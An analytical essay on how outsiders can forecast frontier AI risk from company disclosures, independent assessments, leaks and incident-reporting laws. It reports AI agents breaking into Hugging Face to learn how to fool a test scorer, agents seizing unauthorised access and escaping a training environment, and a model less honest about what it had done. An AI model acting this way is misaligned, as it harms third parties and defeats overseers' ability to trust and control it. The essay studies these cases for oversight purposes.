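The public sentence was a fair statement of the company's best guess, but it left out how uncertain that guess was and how close it was to the company's threshold. Suppose a reader took "significantly faster" to mean at least 1.2 times and thought every value from there to 2 equally likely. The reader's average would be 1.6, while the insiders' central estimate was just below 2. The reader would also rule out values above 2, which the insiders thought plausible. A forecaster using the public sentence would have expected the company to cross its threshold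 in the future, while people with the private report had to consider that the company might already have crossed it.

The sentence wouldn't have misled anyone much about catastrophic risk. METR agreed that this risk was low for the mid-July models even if they had crossed the threshold, which is possible because an early-warning threshold is supposed to come well before the danger.

Whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold for automated AI research depends on the definition, which the company changed during the year and listed among the updates since its previous risk report. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the current version, which has two conditions. Overall capabilities must be improving, or the company must expect them to improve, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. AI must also be a plausible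 cause of the speedup, rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs. In early November, Anthropic told investors in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in its assessment or see the unredacted version, thought the company had already met it.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR had much better access for its own estimate than for its reviews of single documents. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on the assessment from August 12 to October 29, 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use, and held about fifteen interviews.

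Brinsa reports that METR got more access than it expected, although Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR saw scores for unreleased models and the dates when most Anthropic employees could start using them. The dates let it place models that the public never got on the same timeline as the released ones. METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models itself, so in that respect it had less access than it did for the Frontier Risk Report.

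METR published the results on November 5. It measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one. The main analysis compared the index's growth since October 2025 with its growth from March 2024 to October 2025.

| Analysis | Progress compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main benchmark analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
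| Other reasonable ways to analyse the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 wouldn't be surprising |

A factor of 1.9 means that Anthropic made roughly two years' worth of progress, at the old rate, in one year. But the interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions about how hard the benchmark tasks are. Changing the assumptions about difficulty gave a wider range of 1.1 to 2.9. Brinsa notes that METR thought most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well, so the wider range is the better guide to what the benchmarks can show.

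Bot Mutiny gives two possible explanations for the figure of 1.4 times. Anthropic's earlier models may have scored below their actual ability, which would exaggerate the later improvement. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. METR also warned that Anthropic's models were nearing the top score on more and more benchmarks, and that good results on well-specified tasks might not carry over to messier work.

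The estimate also depends on the period chosen for comparison. METR thought Anthropic might have been progressing relatively slowly before late 2025. The company's threshold refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI helped much, so if that rate was 20% higher than METR's baseline, a factor of 1.9 would become about 1.6. But AI was already giving some help in 2025, and if this raised METR's baseline, the true factor is higher than 1.9. These two possibilities are a good reason to be less sure than Cotra that the company has crossed its threshold.

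METR was confident that the acceleration didn't come from faster growth in the computing power used to train models. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration but had played a smaller role in late 2025. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, but some researchers had seen "signs of life".

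The 80% guess may also reconcile METR's estimate with Anthropic's public wording. If progress has doubled and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, AI alone has sped up progress about 1.8 times. Anthropic's sentence in August was about the speed-up from AI, so it could still have been true in October. The company's threshold is a doubling of overall progress with AI as a plausible cause, so Anthropic could have crossed it while that sentence was still true.

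In interviews, METR heard explanations for the acceleration that a benchmark could not provide. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the acceleration came from AI.

In informal Slack polls, the company's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Under Redwood Research's formula for converting staff speed into AI progress, if staff really were 12 times faster, overall progress would be 1.7 to 4.1 times faster, depending on how much a shortage of computing power holds researchers back. The poll is therefore compatible with METR's estimate, but also with a much higher one.

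### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic let METR share its highest-level conclusions about risk but redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. The withheld material included key intermediate measurements, estimates of progress in algorithms, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, according to Bot Mutiny. METR couldn't describe some of the redactions clearly without revealing what Anthropic had removed.

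METR quotes Anthropic as saying the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its Responsible Scaling Officer, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He conceded that the redactions would make the work harder for outsiders to check, but said the redacted details had commercial value and might help rival labs speed up.

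This explanation is plausible. A competitor that knew which methods had helped most and where Anthropic was stuck would know where to spend its own money. But forecasters need the same facts to estimate how fast AI will improve next year.

The redactions were probably not meant to hide bad news, since readers still learned that progress had roughly doubled, that AI was probably the main reason, and that the August report had understated how close the company was to its threshold. This is weaker evidence of Anthropic's good faith than it seems, because METR's terms gave it sole control of its conclusions, but Anthropic did invite METR in on those terms. Chan and Huamani note that it did so while preparing for what could be the biggest stock market listing ever, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down during the assessment. A finding of very fast progress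 could please investors and support Amodei's warning, so it's hard to say which result the company would have preferred.

METR made three assessments in 2026 under different terms:

| Assessment | What METR worked from | Companies' control over the text | What they removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report | Internal models and non-public information | Redacting their own information, or leaving silently | Some supporting details |
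| Review of Anthropic's misalignment section, October | The internal risk report | Vetoing the review or redacting any part of it | Nothing |
| Acceleration assessment, November | Internal data and about fifteen interviews | Redacting non-public information | Most of the most informative evidence |

How much the companies removed is a poor basis for ranking these assessments. Evaluators with better access usually learn more secrets, so a heavily redacted report can still tell the public more than an intact one. Jurkovic and colleagues worked under the strictest terms, since Anthropic could have blocked publication of their review. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions and made only minor changes in response to its feedback. But they had also seen very little that a competitor could use.

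The terms for disclosing redactions had also improved by November. For the acceleration assessment, METR had the right to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material, and it described every redaction that was important to its conclusions. This matters because, as in Dye's model, a company can hide bad news when the public can't tell whether it has any evidence. A marked redaction shows that the evidence exists, though readers must still decide whether the company is protecting a trade secret or its reputation.

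The November assessment had limits besides redactions. Halfway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion about it. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work. METR also noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Bot Mutiny lists all of these from METR's own disclosures, and no outsider could have found them independently.

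Anthropic also had a copy of its model Mythos 5 check a draft of its August report. It gave the model access to internal Slack channels, documents and code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented, left out or over-redacted anything. The review took 24 minutes, according to The Next Web, and began with a conflict-of-interest disclosure, since a Claude model was judging claims about Claude models. A model can search far more material than a few visitors could read. But Anthropic built this one and chose its instructions, and the report has to assess possible faults in Anthropic's models, so outsiders can't give the model's approval much weight.

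### How much the redacted evidence mattered

Comparing METR's overall judgement with the public benchmark results gives a rough idea of what the redacted evidence added. The benchmark analyses gave values from 1.1 to 2.9. Based on everything it had seen, METR settled on about 2 and wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3. The two ranges measure slightly different things, but they are so similar that the redacted evidence can't have narrowed METR's uncertainty about speed much. It may have done more to persuade METR that the middle of the range was right.

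The redactions probably limit the public more on the question of what is causing the acceleration. Cotra points out that Anthropic removed METR's reasons for believing that AI is causing most of the continuing acceleration. The public has the 80% figure and METR's warning that it is very uncertain, but almost nothing to check it against. Forecasts depend heavily on this figure. If extra staff caused most of the acceleration, it will last only as long as the company can keep hiring at that pace, but if AI did, better AI will also speed up the next round of research.

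This matters more because competent evaluators could disagree about the hidden evidence. METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very uncertain how to put it together. Brinsa adds that most of METR's team, but not all, accepted the central estimate. A different group of evaluators might have arrived at 1.5 or 2.5 from the same files.

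Even so, the conclusions changed some outsiders' minds. Cotra called the assessment the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years and wrote that, taken naively, it implied much faster progress than most outside researchers had projected. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Mowshowitz changed his own forecast only slightly because he had already believed the companies' claims, and Anthropic had given a figure of at least 1.5 times in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 about six weeks earlier.

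Mowshowitz also shows that METR's data on newer, unreleased models make it hard to believe that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace. A sceptic could have argued this from the public models alone. The internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 times, in an earlier Anthropic system card, to about 1.9. The increase is small, but it suggests a lasting change in pace, which is a much better guide to next year's progress than a one-off jump.

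An outsider can also work out consequences from the headline figure alone. Cotra used it to estimate how much AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers. Capabilities depend on training compute and on how efficiently the company uses it, and only the efficiency comes from research. Suppose efficiency normally provides two-thirds of progress and compute one-third. For total progress to double while compute grows at its old rate, efficiency's contribution has to rise from ⅔ to 5/3 of the old total, a factor of 2.5. If each normally provides half, efficiency's contribution has to triple. Cotra allowed for a range of 2 to 3 times.

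Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and computing power matter equally, and computing power for experiments doesn't grow faster, labour has to increase by the square of the gain in efficiency, or 4 to 9 times. Cotra raised this to about 10, because new ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. That is close to the factor of 12 in the Slack polls, which is mildly reassuring, but most of the assumptions in the calculation are guesses. The result also depends on AI having caused the doubling, which is the part of METR's case that outsiders can least check.

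### Why readers need more than a verdict

If readers knew that METR was always right, they would need only its conclusions. The earlier example of a thousand AI models can be used to work out how much readers learn from a verdict when the evaluator sometimes makes mistakes. In that example, 900 models have a 2% risk of serious harm and 100 have a 30% risk. Suppose an evaluator sees the company's private test results but may publish only one word for each model, "safe" or "dangerous", and misjudges one in ten models in each group.

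The evaluator calls 180 models dangerous, and 90 of them are. The correct risk for a model in this group is 16%, and for each of the other 820 it's about 2.3%. A regulator who steps in above 10% would catch 90 of the 100 dangerous models, compared with none if the public knew nothing about individual models.

| What readers have | Typical gap from insiders |
|---|---|
| No information about individual models | 8.4 points |
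| Verdicts, with a correct idea of how often they are wrong | 6.6 points |
| Verdicts that they believe are always right | 8.9 points |

Readers who believe every verdict do slightly worse than readers who have none. They assign a 30% risk to 90 safer models and a 2% risk to ten dangerous ones, and these errors outweigh what they gain from the correct verdicts. Believing every verdict helps on this measure only if the evaluator is wrong less than about 9% of the time. So readers need to know how reliable the evaluator is to benefit from a verdict, and they can't easily find out if they never see the evidence.

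Cotra argues for what she calls evidence transparency, which means publishing as much as possible of the evidence behind a conclusion. One of her arguments is that if evaluators gave only high-level judgements, nobody could tell whether they had investigated well, and companies could more easily get away with hiring friendly ones. Even with the evidence published, outsiders would still have to trust that evaluators weren't lying about what they saw, but they wouldn't have to trust the evaluators' judgement on hard scientific questions.

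Cotra also thinks published evidence would help the companies learn from one another. Competitors find it socially and legally difficult to share details in private, so their researchers study each other's papers, system cards and risk reports to see how others handle alignment training or monitoring, but these documents are usually too vague to copy from. Publication would also bring in scientists from outside the industry. These scientists would probably want stricter safety standards, because they would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else but gain much less than employees from moving fast.

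For now, Cotra would rather have evaluators produce new evidence than verify what companies say, partly because no company's public claims cover all the important questions about loss of control. An evaluator could confirm every claim in a risk report and still leave large gaps. She would like investigators to form their own hypotheses about the risk and look for ways to test them, as other scientists do.

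Cotra's argument for publication is strongest for evidence about safety. If a company publishes the details of how it monitors its agents, its rivals can become safer by copying them. Details about research speed could instead help rivals build more capable models sooner, so anyone who worries about the pace of AI has a reason to want them kept secret. Anthropic's redactions covered evidence about research speed. Cotra's argument would be much harder to answer if a company removed the same share of an evaluator's findings about alignment or safeguards.

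Cotra accepts that evaluators can't publish everything. When METR investigated OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, it published an appendix on its methods but not the prompts or code it used. She thought a careful reader of that report could interpret the findings about as well as she could, which was not true of the November assessment.

Some of the evidence could go to a smaller audience instead. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepted them in exchange for the assessment. He endorsed the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic to see the full version. Legislators could then act on the evidence without handing it to competitors, although the public would have to trust the legislators too.

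### Embedded assessments

Several AI companies now say they will let evaluators work inside them. In an embedded assessment, independent evaluators get much the same access as an employee to a company's internal systems, staff and documents, usually in its offices. Amodei has committed Anthropic to ongoing assessments of this kind, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has promised evaluators similar access. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft have expressed general support.

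The most detailed proposal is *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper led by researchers at the think tank GovAI. It notes that inspectors already work on site in nuclear power, banking and meat production. But AI evaluators have mostly tested models over the internet before release, which shows little about how a company uses and controls those models internally.

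The paper describes two pilots. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks testing some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents. That summer, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident. They couldn't query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. There was also so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Evaluators working on site also need access to the right systems and enough time to use them.

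Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators see whatever employees doing similar work can see, and that a company give reasons whenever it refuses a request. Assessments would run continuously and cover at least three subjects: how the company monitors its internal agents, what it allows those agents to do, and whether its models are aligned. The evaluators would publish a detailed report at least every three months. The company would have a narrow right to redact sensitive information but couldn't remove a finding because it was unfavourable, and the evaluators would say whether any redaction affected their conclusions.

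The company would then have to publish a plan for the recommendations it accepted and report on its progress. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to its board or a similar body, and to a government agency if nothing else had worked.

These rules would fix several faults in the pilots and in METR's other work. A company could not quietly withdraw from a continuous assessment, at least once it had announced the assessment. Quarterly reports would shorten delays like the wait until November for METR's opinion of the mid-July models. A company that wanted to drop a planned check would have to explain why. The paper suggests contractual cooling-off periods to protect trade secrets, and these could also prevent conflicts of interest like the job offer to a member of METR's team.

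But the rules would probably have made little difference to the November redactions. Details that could help competitors are sensitive by almost any definition, and METR had already told readers where the missing material mattered. The proposal would give evaluators better evidence more quickly, but on questions about research speed, most readers would still have to trust the evaluators' interpretation of it.

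A second evaluator would help with that. Charnock and colleagues suggest involving several organisations where one lacks the expertise, but there is also a statistical reason. Suppose two evaluators study the same private results in the example above, and each misjudges one model in ten, independently of the other. When both call a model dangerous, its risk is about 27%. When both call it safe, the risk is about 2%, and when they disagree it's 4.8%, the same as for a model nobody has examined. The typical gap between readers' and insiders' risk estimates falls from 6.6 points to about 4.5.

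The evaluators would also disagree on 18% of the models. Readers could infer from that figure an error rate of about one in ten, and so learn how far to trust the verdicts without seeing the evidence. This works only if the mistakes are independent. Two teams that relied on the same summaries from the company, or interviewed the same fifteen people, could agree and both be wrong.

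## Disclosure that companies do not choose: incidents, staff and legal duties

METR and other outside evaluators see a company's evidence by invitation. Other evidence gets out whether or not the company wants it to, because a victim notices an attack, an outside tester records what a model did, an employee talks to a reporter, or a law requires a report. This evidence is highly valuable to forecasters because the company hasn't picked it for what it shows.

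Disclosure that companies do not choose still depends on what people happen to notice. Hugging Face, an online library of AI models and datasets, noticed when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Anthropic's models hacked into three outside companies undetected until Anthropic searched its own records. If these four victims were typical, there would be about four intrusions for every one that a victim reports. But four cases are far too few to rely on, and a 95% interval for the share that victims notice runs from about 1% to 81%. Victims are also more likely to notice large attacks, so a list of the attacks they report makes the typical incident look worse than it is and the total number look smaller.

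### How the public learned of the 2026 cases

The attack on Hugging Face ended on July 13, and the company disclosed it on July 16. OpenAI found evidence on July 20 that its own agents were responsible and said so the next day (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). On July 19, OpenAI's agents also gained administrator-level access to part of its own research infrastructure. The public learned of this on August 26 from OpenAI's technical report, which Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarised.

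The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) dates Anthropic's first three incidents to between April and July. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, disclosed in its *Incident Report* that agents it was testing had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that another OpenAI model escaped from a restricted training environment on September 20. Eight days later, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had cancelled a model called GPT-6.1 Astra.

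| Case | When it happened | When the public learned | Delay | Route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | July 8–13 | July 16; OpenAI's role on July 21 | 3 days; 8 days | The victim, then OpenAI |
| OpenAI agents breach the company's own research infrastructure | July 19 | August 26 | 38 days | OpenAI's technical report |
| Claude models break into three organisations | April–July | July 30 | Up to about 4 months | Anthropic's search of its records |
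| Claude model breaks into a fourth organisation | January | September | About 8 months | Anthropic, while gathering material for METR |
| Agents under test at AISI act against real people and organisations | Late July | August 4 | Under two weeks | The government tester |
| OpenAI model escapes a training environment | September 20 | By September 26 | Under a week | OpenAI |
| GPT-6.1 Astra falls short in safety tests | Before September 28 | September 28 | Unknown | Wall Street Journal, with OpenAI's cooperation |

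Each delay has two parts, the time before anyone notices and the time between noticing and publication. Nearly all of the delay in Anthropic's January case came before the company noticed. An internal monitor raised an alert on the same day as the July 19 breach, so nearly all of that delay came after the breach was noticed. No outside victim could have reported it, so OpenAI could decide when to publish.

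Companies can also notice a warning sign without understanding it. An OpenAI team saw agents reaching the internet without permission about a month before a monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27. After the alert, on-call staff decided that the test didn't need to stop. OpenAI conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

A company's statements during a delay can be accurate and still mislead. On July 28, OpenAI (2026) wrote that it had not identified any other activity as severe or as large as the Hugging Face intrusion. A reader could easily have taken this to rule out something like the July 19 breach. OpenAI may have been comparing attacks on other companies, or may still have been investigating its own systems. The outside investigation by METR and Redwood Research did not cover the July 19 breach, because OpenAI had asked them to look only at July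 7 to 13.

That investigation corrected OpenAI's initial claim that the agents attacked to get the solutions to a test. METR and Redwood Research found that the agents could already produce answers and attacked mainly to learn how to fool the test's automatic scorer. An agent that tries to hide its cheating is more worrying than one that goes too far to solve a problem, so the correction matters for forecasts of misalignment. Hugging Face's report, which came out four weeks before OpenAI's, included code and evidence from its systems. Forlini found the later report less technical and noted that it left out the prompt OpenAI's researchers had given the agents.

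Hugging Face's announcement also led to disclosures about other companies' models. Anthropic searched its records because of what OpenAI had disclosed, and Meta said within weeks that its models had also hacked real systems during testing. Nobody can know how much of this the public would have learned if OpenAI's agents had attacked a company with a weaker security team. OpenAI had apparently not noticed the intrusion when Hugging Face announced it, so forecasters can learn more from the case about how much can go unnoticed than about OpenAI's candour.

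### A model that failed its tests

Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported that OpenAI had dropped its planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because of concerns its researchers raised during internal testing. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and more inclined to continue with a task without asking permission. OpenAI confirmed the decision the same day, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

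Jain gave an interview, so this was hardly a leak against the company's wishes, but it exposed a gap in the usual disclosure system. Companies publish system cards for models they release, so a model that does badly enough to be cancelled may never get one. In the earlier example, 100 of 1,000 models get a bad test result. Suppose the company cancels half of those 100 and publishes an honest card for every model it releases. Readers will see bad results for 50 of 950 models, or 5.3%, when the true rate is 10%.

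The lower figure is the right one for estimating the risk to customers, but not for estimating how often training produces a dangerous model or what could happen inside a company that keeps using models it has decided not to sell.

### How the threat of a leak affects what companies publish

Leaks inform the public directly, but they can also make companies less willing to publish. In the version of Dye's model described earlier, safety scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, three in four companies hold evidence, and companies publish any score above 1/3. Now suppose that half of all withheld results leak. The companies that remain silent then include fewer with bad results, so the public thinks better of them, and silence becomes more attractive. If *t* is the lowest score a company would publish, it must equal the average safety of the companies the public has heard nothing about:

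*t* = (0.25 × ½ + 0.375*t* × *t*/2) / (0.25 + 0.375*t*)

The threshold is about 0.39, so companies that score between 0.33 and 0.39 stop publishing. If the public punishes concealment by rating a company 0.1 below its true score when a withheld result leaks, the threshold falls to about 0.29.

| Assumption | Lowest score published | Share of companies whose score the public learns |
|---|---|---|
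| No leaks | 0.33 | 50% |
| Half of withheld results leak | 0.39 | 60% |
| Half leak, and the public punishes concealment | 0.29 | 64% |

Leaks help the public in both cases, but they only make companies more open if being caught costs more than publishing would have.

### What employees can disclose

Employees know about far more than outsiders do, including tests of models that are never released. Besides the confidentiality agreements that the 2024 open letter objected to, OpenAI had exit agreements that barred departing staff from criticising the company. Those who refused to sign risked losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI dropped these terms in 2024 after they became public.

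California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has given some employees legal protection since January 1, 2026. According to the law firm ZwillGen, companies may not have rules that stop a covered employee from disclosing information if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the company is endangering the public or breaking the act. The protection covers employees whose work involves assessing the risk of critical safety incidents (CalMatters, 2025), so an engineer on another team who came across a bad result might not qualify.

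The act protects employees who report to the state attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company with the power to investigate, but not those who go to a journalist. It also exempts employees' reports from California's Public Records Act, according to a summary of the bill by the California Legislature, so the public can't use that law to obtain them. A protected report could therefore prompt officials to act without changing any public forecast.

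Staff have so far told the press mostly about events and company practices, not test results. In early 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and stole details about its technology. According to CryptoSlate, executives told staff that April but did not tell the public or the police. The New York Times revealed the breach in July 2024, citing people familiar with the incident. Current and former staff also told the Financial Times about Google DeepMind's embargo on research papers. Few people have access to any particular test result, so an employee who leaked one would be easier to identify.

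Testimony about practices still helps people interpret a company's silence. In the earlier example, a company tests 90% of its models and publishes only good results, and a reader should estimate the risk from an unreported model at 17%. If a former employee revealed that the company tests every model, the reader would know that every unreported model had a bad result and should raise the estimate to 30%.

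### What the laws require

As of December 5, 2026, California's act and the EU's rules for general-purpose AI were in force. New York's and Illinois' laws had passed but would not take effect until January 1, 2027, and some of Illinois' duties would start a year later. At the federal level, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* noted that regulation is very light and that companies decide for themselves when to report worrying behaviour.

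| Law | In force? | Deadline for reporting incidents | Who receives the report | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Yes | 15 days; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services | Safety frameworks, reports on released models and, from 2027, an anonymised annual summary of incidents |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, for companies that signed it | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The EU's AI Office | Summaries of frameworks and model reports, where needed to deal with the risk |
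| New York, RAISE Act | From January 2027 | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Safety frameworks |
| Illinois, SB 315 | From January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 | 72 hours; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Emergency Management Agency and attorney general | Safety frameworks and a version of each annual audit |

California defines a critical safety incident as one in which a model's behaviour causes or materially risks death, serious injury or loss of control over the system, according to ZwillGen's summary. Companies have 15 days after discovering an incident to report it (Goodwin, 2025). If the Hugging Face intrusion met the definition, OpenAI had until August 4 to report it to the state, two weeks after it had told the public. Incident reports are exempt from records requests (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025), so the public can't find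 out whether OpenAI filed one. The state may pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies.

Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. The statute, quoted on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, requires this every three months or on "another reasonable schedule" that the developer chooses. These summaries are exempt from records requests too. Fines under the act can reach $1 million per violation.

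New York's RAISE Act also requires regular summaries on internal use, and its registration requirement will help the state identify which developers the act covers. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) found that both states ask for confidential summaries of risk, not the underlying test data, and have no independent way to verify them. It also found no whistleblower protection in New York's act. Both laws explicitly cover internal use but leave key terms such as "extensively" undefined, which gives companies room to decide whether a duty applies.

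Companies can sign the EU's Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act, though Meta declined to. The duties behind the code took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Signatories give the AI Office a detailed report on each model when they put it on the market, including how they have used it to develop or oversee other models. For a model that stays inside the company, the main document is a high-level safety framework, but the duty to report serious incidents applies throughout a model's life.

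**Illinois.** *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 315, signed in July 2026, as the first state law to require developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Accounts differ on how much of the audit the public will see. Illinois Senate Democrats wrote that companies must publish redacted audit reports, but Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes a "high-level summary", due within 30 days. A summary might give only a verdict, without the test results and reasoning that a redacted report could contain. The audits examine compliance with the law, so even a full report might contain little information about how dangerous a model is.

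Shorter reporting deadlines will do less than they appear to. The 72-hour deadlines in New York and Illinois would produce a report 12 days sooner than California's 15-day deadline, but no deadline that starts at discovery would have shortened the months that Anthropic's January intrusion went unnoticed.

### Reports that only a regulator reads

A confidential report informs the regulator but not the public, so the public's best forecast of each model's risk stays the same. If the public thinks regulators make companies more careful, it might reasonably lower its forecast a little for every model, but it still couldn't tell which models were dangerous.

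If the company that tests 900 of its 1,000 models and publishes only the 810 good results had to send all 900 results to a regulator, the regulator's estimates would match the company's own. The typical gap between the public's estimates and the company's would still be 7.6 percentage points for naive readers and 5.5 for correctly sceptical ones.

Suppose the regulator then published the totals of 900 models tested and 90 bad results. Readers could work out that 90 of the 190 models without a published result had done badly, and that the average risk for those 190 was 17%. The gap for naive readers would fall to 5.5 points. Sceptical readers, who had already guessed the totals correctly, would learn nothing. The gap would close completely only if the regulator named the 90 models.

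From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about incidents. The report can correct the public's view of how common incidents are, but readers won't be able to use it to compare companies or models. It will also count only incidents that companies have discovered and reported, so a rise from one year to the next could simply mean that companies searched harder.

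A regulator that publishes nothing can still reveal information through its actions. If the regulator in the example could block every model with a risk above 10%, the public would see it block the 90 models with bad results and could infer that the others had a risk of 10% or less. SB 53 gives California no power to block a release, so forecasters can't learn anything this way.

### Proposals for models in internal use

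The laws tell companies to report on their internal use of AI but say little about what a report should contain. Charnock and colleagues suggest specific questions in their paper on internal deployments:

| Subject | Examples of what companies would disclose |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | Scores on tests of AI research ability; how internal models differ from public ones; the share of the company's computing power for running models that goes to internal ones |
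| Use | Which tasks the models do; how long they work without human direction; how much of what they change in the training process a human expert reviews |
| Safeguards | What monitoring exists; whether staff have tried to make a model fool it; results of alignment tests |
| Governance | Which uses the company forbids; who has access; how it responds to worrying behaviour |

The figures on use would probably be the most valuable to forecasters. A model that works for days without supervision and whose changes nobody reviews can do far more damage than one that works for minutes at a time, even if both get the same test scores. Public information about safeguards can also be misleading about internal use. Alan Chan, a researcher at GovAI, told reporters that companies had run internal models with "cyber safeguards off" (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). Chan suggested that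 the tests companies publish before a release may not represent how they have used the model.

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues) proposes a single report that would satisfy the rules in California, New York and the EU. A company would write one whenever it began using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, and would argue in it that the model was safe to use. This would improve on a quarterly schedule. Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. A six-week period has a slightly less than even chance of including a quarterly reporting date, so it could easily have passed without a summary being due.

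But both proposals would keep some of the most sensitive information from the public. Maheshwari and colleagues would send their indicators of insider threats mainly to regulators. Charnock and colleagues would publish high-level summaries and give the details to regulators or trusted third parties. Unless the summaries contain numbers, they could leave out as much as Anthropic's public sentence on research speed did in August.

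### The costs of required disclosure

Disclosure could also help competitors. Figures on computing power could reveal a company's research strategy, and details of a model's origins could give away a new training run long before release. Charnock and colleagues add that if a company announced a large shift of computing power towards internal use, its rivals might feel forced to do the same, which would speed up the race that worries many of the people asking for disclosure. They suggest publishing after a short delay, or giving a relative measure instead of the raw amount. Forecasters would lose fairly little either way, because they could estimate the pace of progress from the growth in a company's computing power without knowing how many chips it has.

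A detailed description of a monitoring system could help an attacker or a misaligned model avoid it. This is a good reason to withhold attack methods or the exact weakness in a safeguard, but a much weaker reason to withhold that a safeguard failed, how long it was off or how many people could have exploited the failure. Anthropic published all three facts about a failure of its bioweapon filters after fixing it.

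**Legal exposure.** The week OpenAI published its technical report on the Hugging Face attack, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company, and other states' attorneys general asked it to preserve internal documents. A frank account of what went wrong helps forecasters, but it also helps anyone who wants to sue, so OpenAI and other companies have reason to write vaguer reports in future. Charnock and colleagues, in their paper on embedded assessments, suggest agreeing in advance how evaluators will publish findings and what happens if a court demands them. Lawmakers could also set lighter penalties for incidents that a company reports promptly and heavier ones for those it hides. Without the heavier penalties, the risk of exposure may not make companies any more open, as in the example of leaked safety scores.

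**Weaker incentives to test.** A duty to report what a company discovers can discourage it from looking, as Polinsky and Shavell predict using a model. If the reporting deadline were counted from discovery, a company that never searched its records would have nothing to report and would miss no deadline. Lawmakers could require regular searches and have an independent auditor confirm them. Illinois might be able to do this once its audits begin in 2028.

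These drawbacks are smallest for incidents. A useful public notice would need only the date of the incident, the date the company discovered it, how serious it was, and how many records the company had searched. Those facts would do almost nothing to help a rival build a better model or an attacker repeat the incident. They might still help a prosecutor, so companies would probably resist publishing even this much unless the law required it.

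## Why pooling outside opinions cannot recover hidden evidence

People who can't see a company's evidence often combine opinions instead, by averaging forecasts, convening expert panels, or watching prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. These methods work well when each person knows something different, but they help much less when everyone has read the same system cards.

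### What crowds and markets do well

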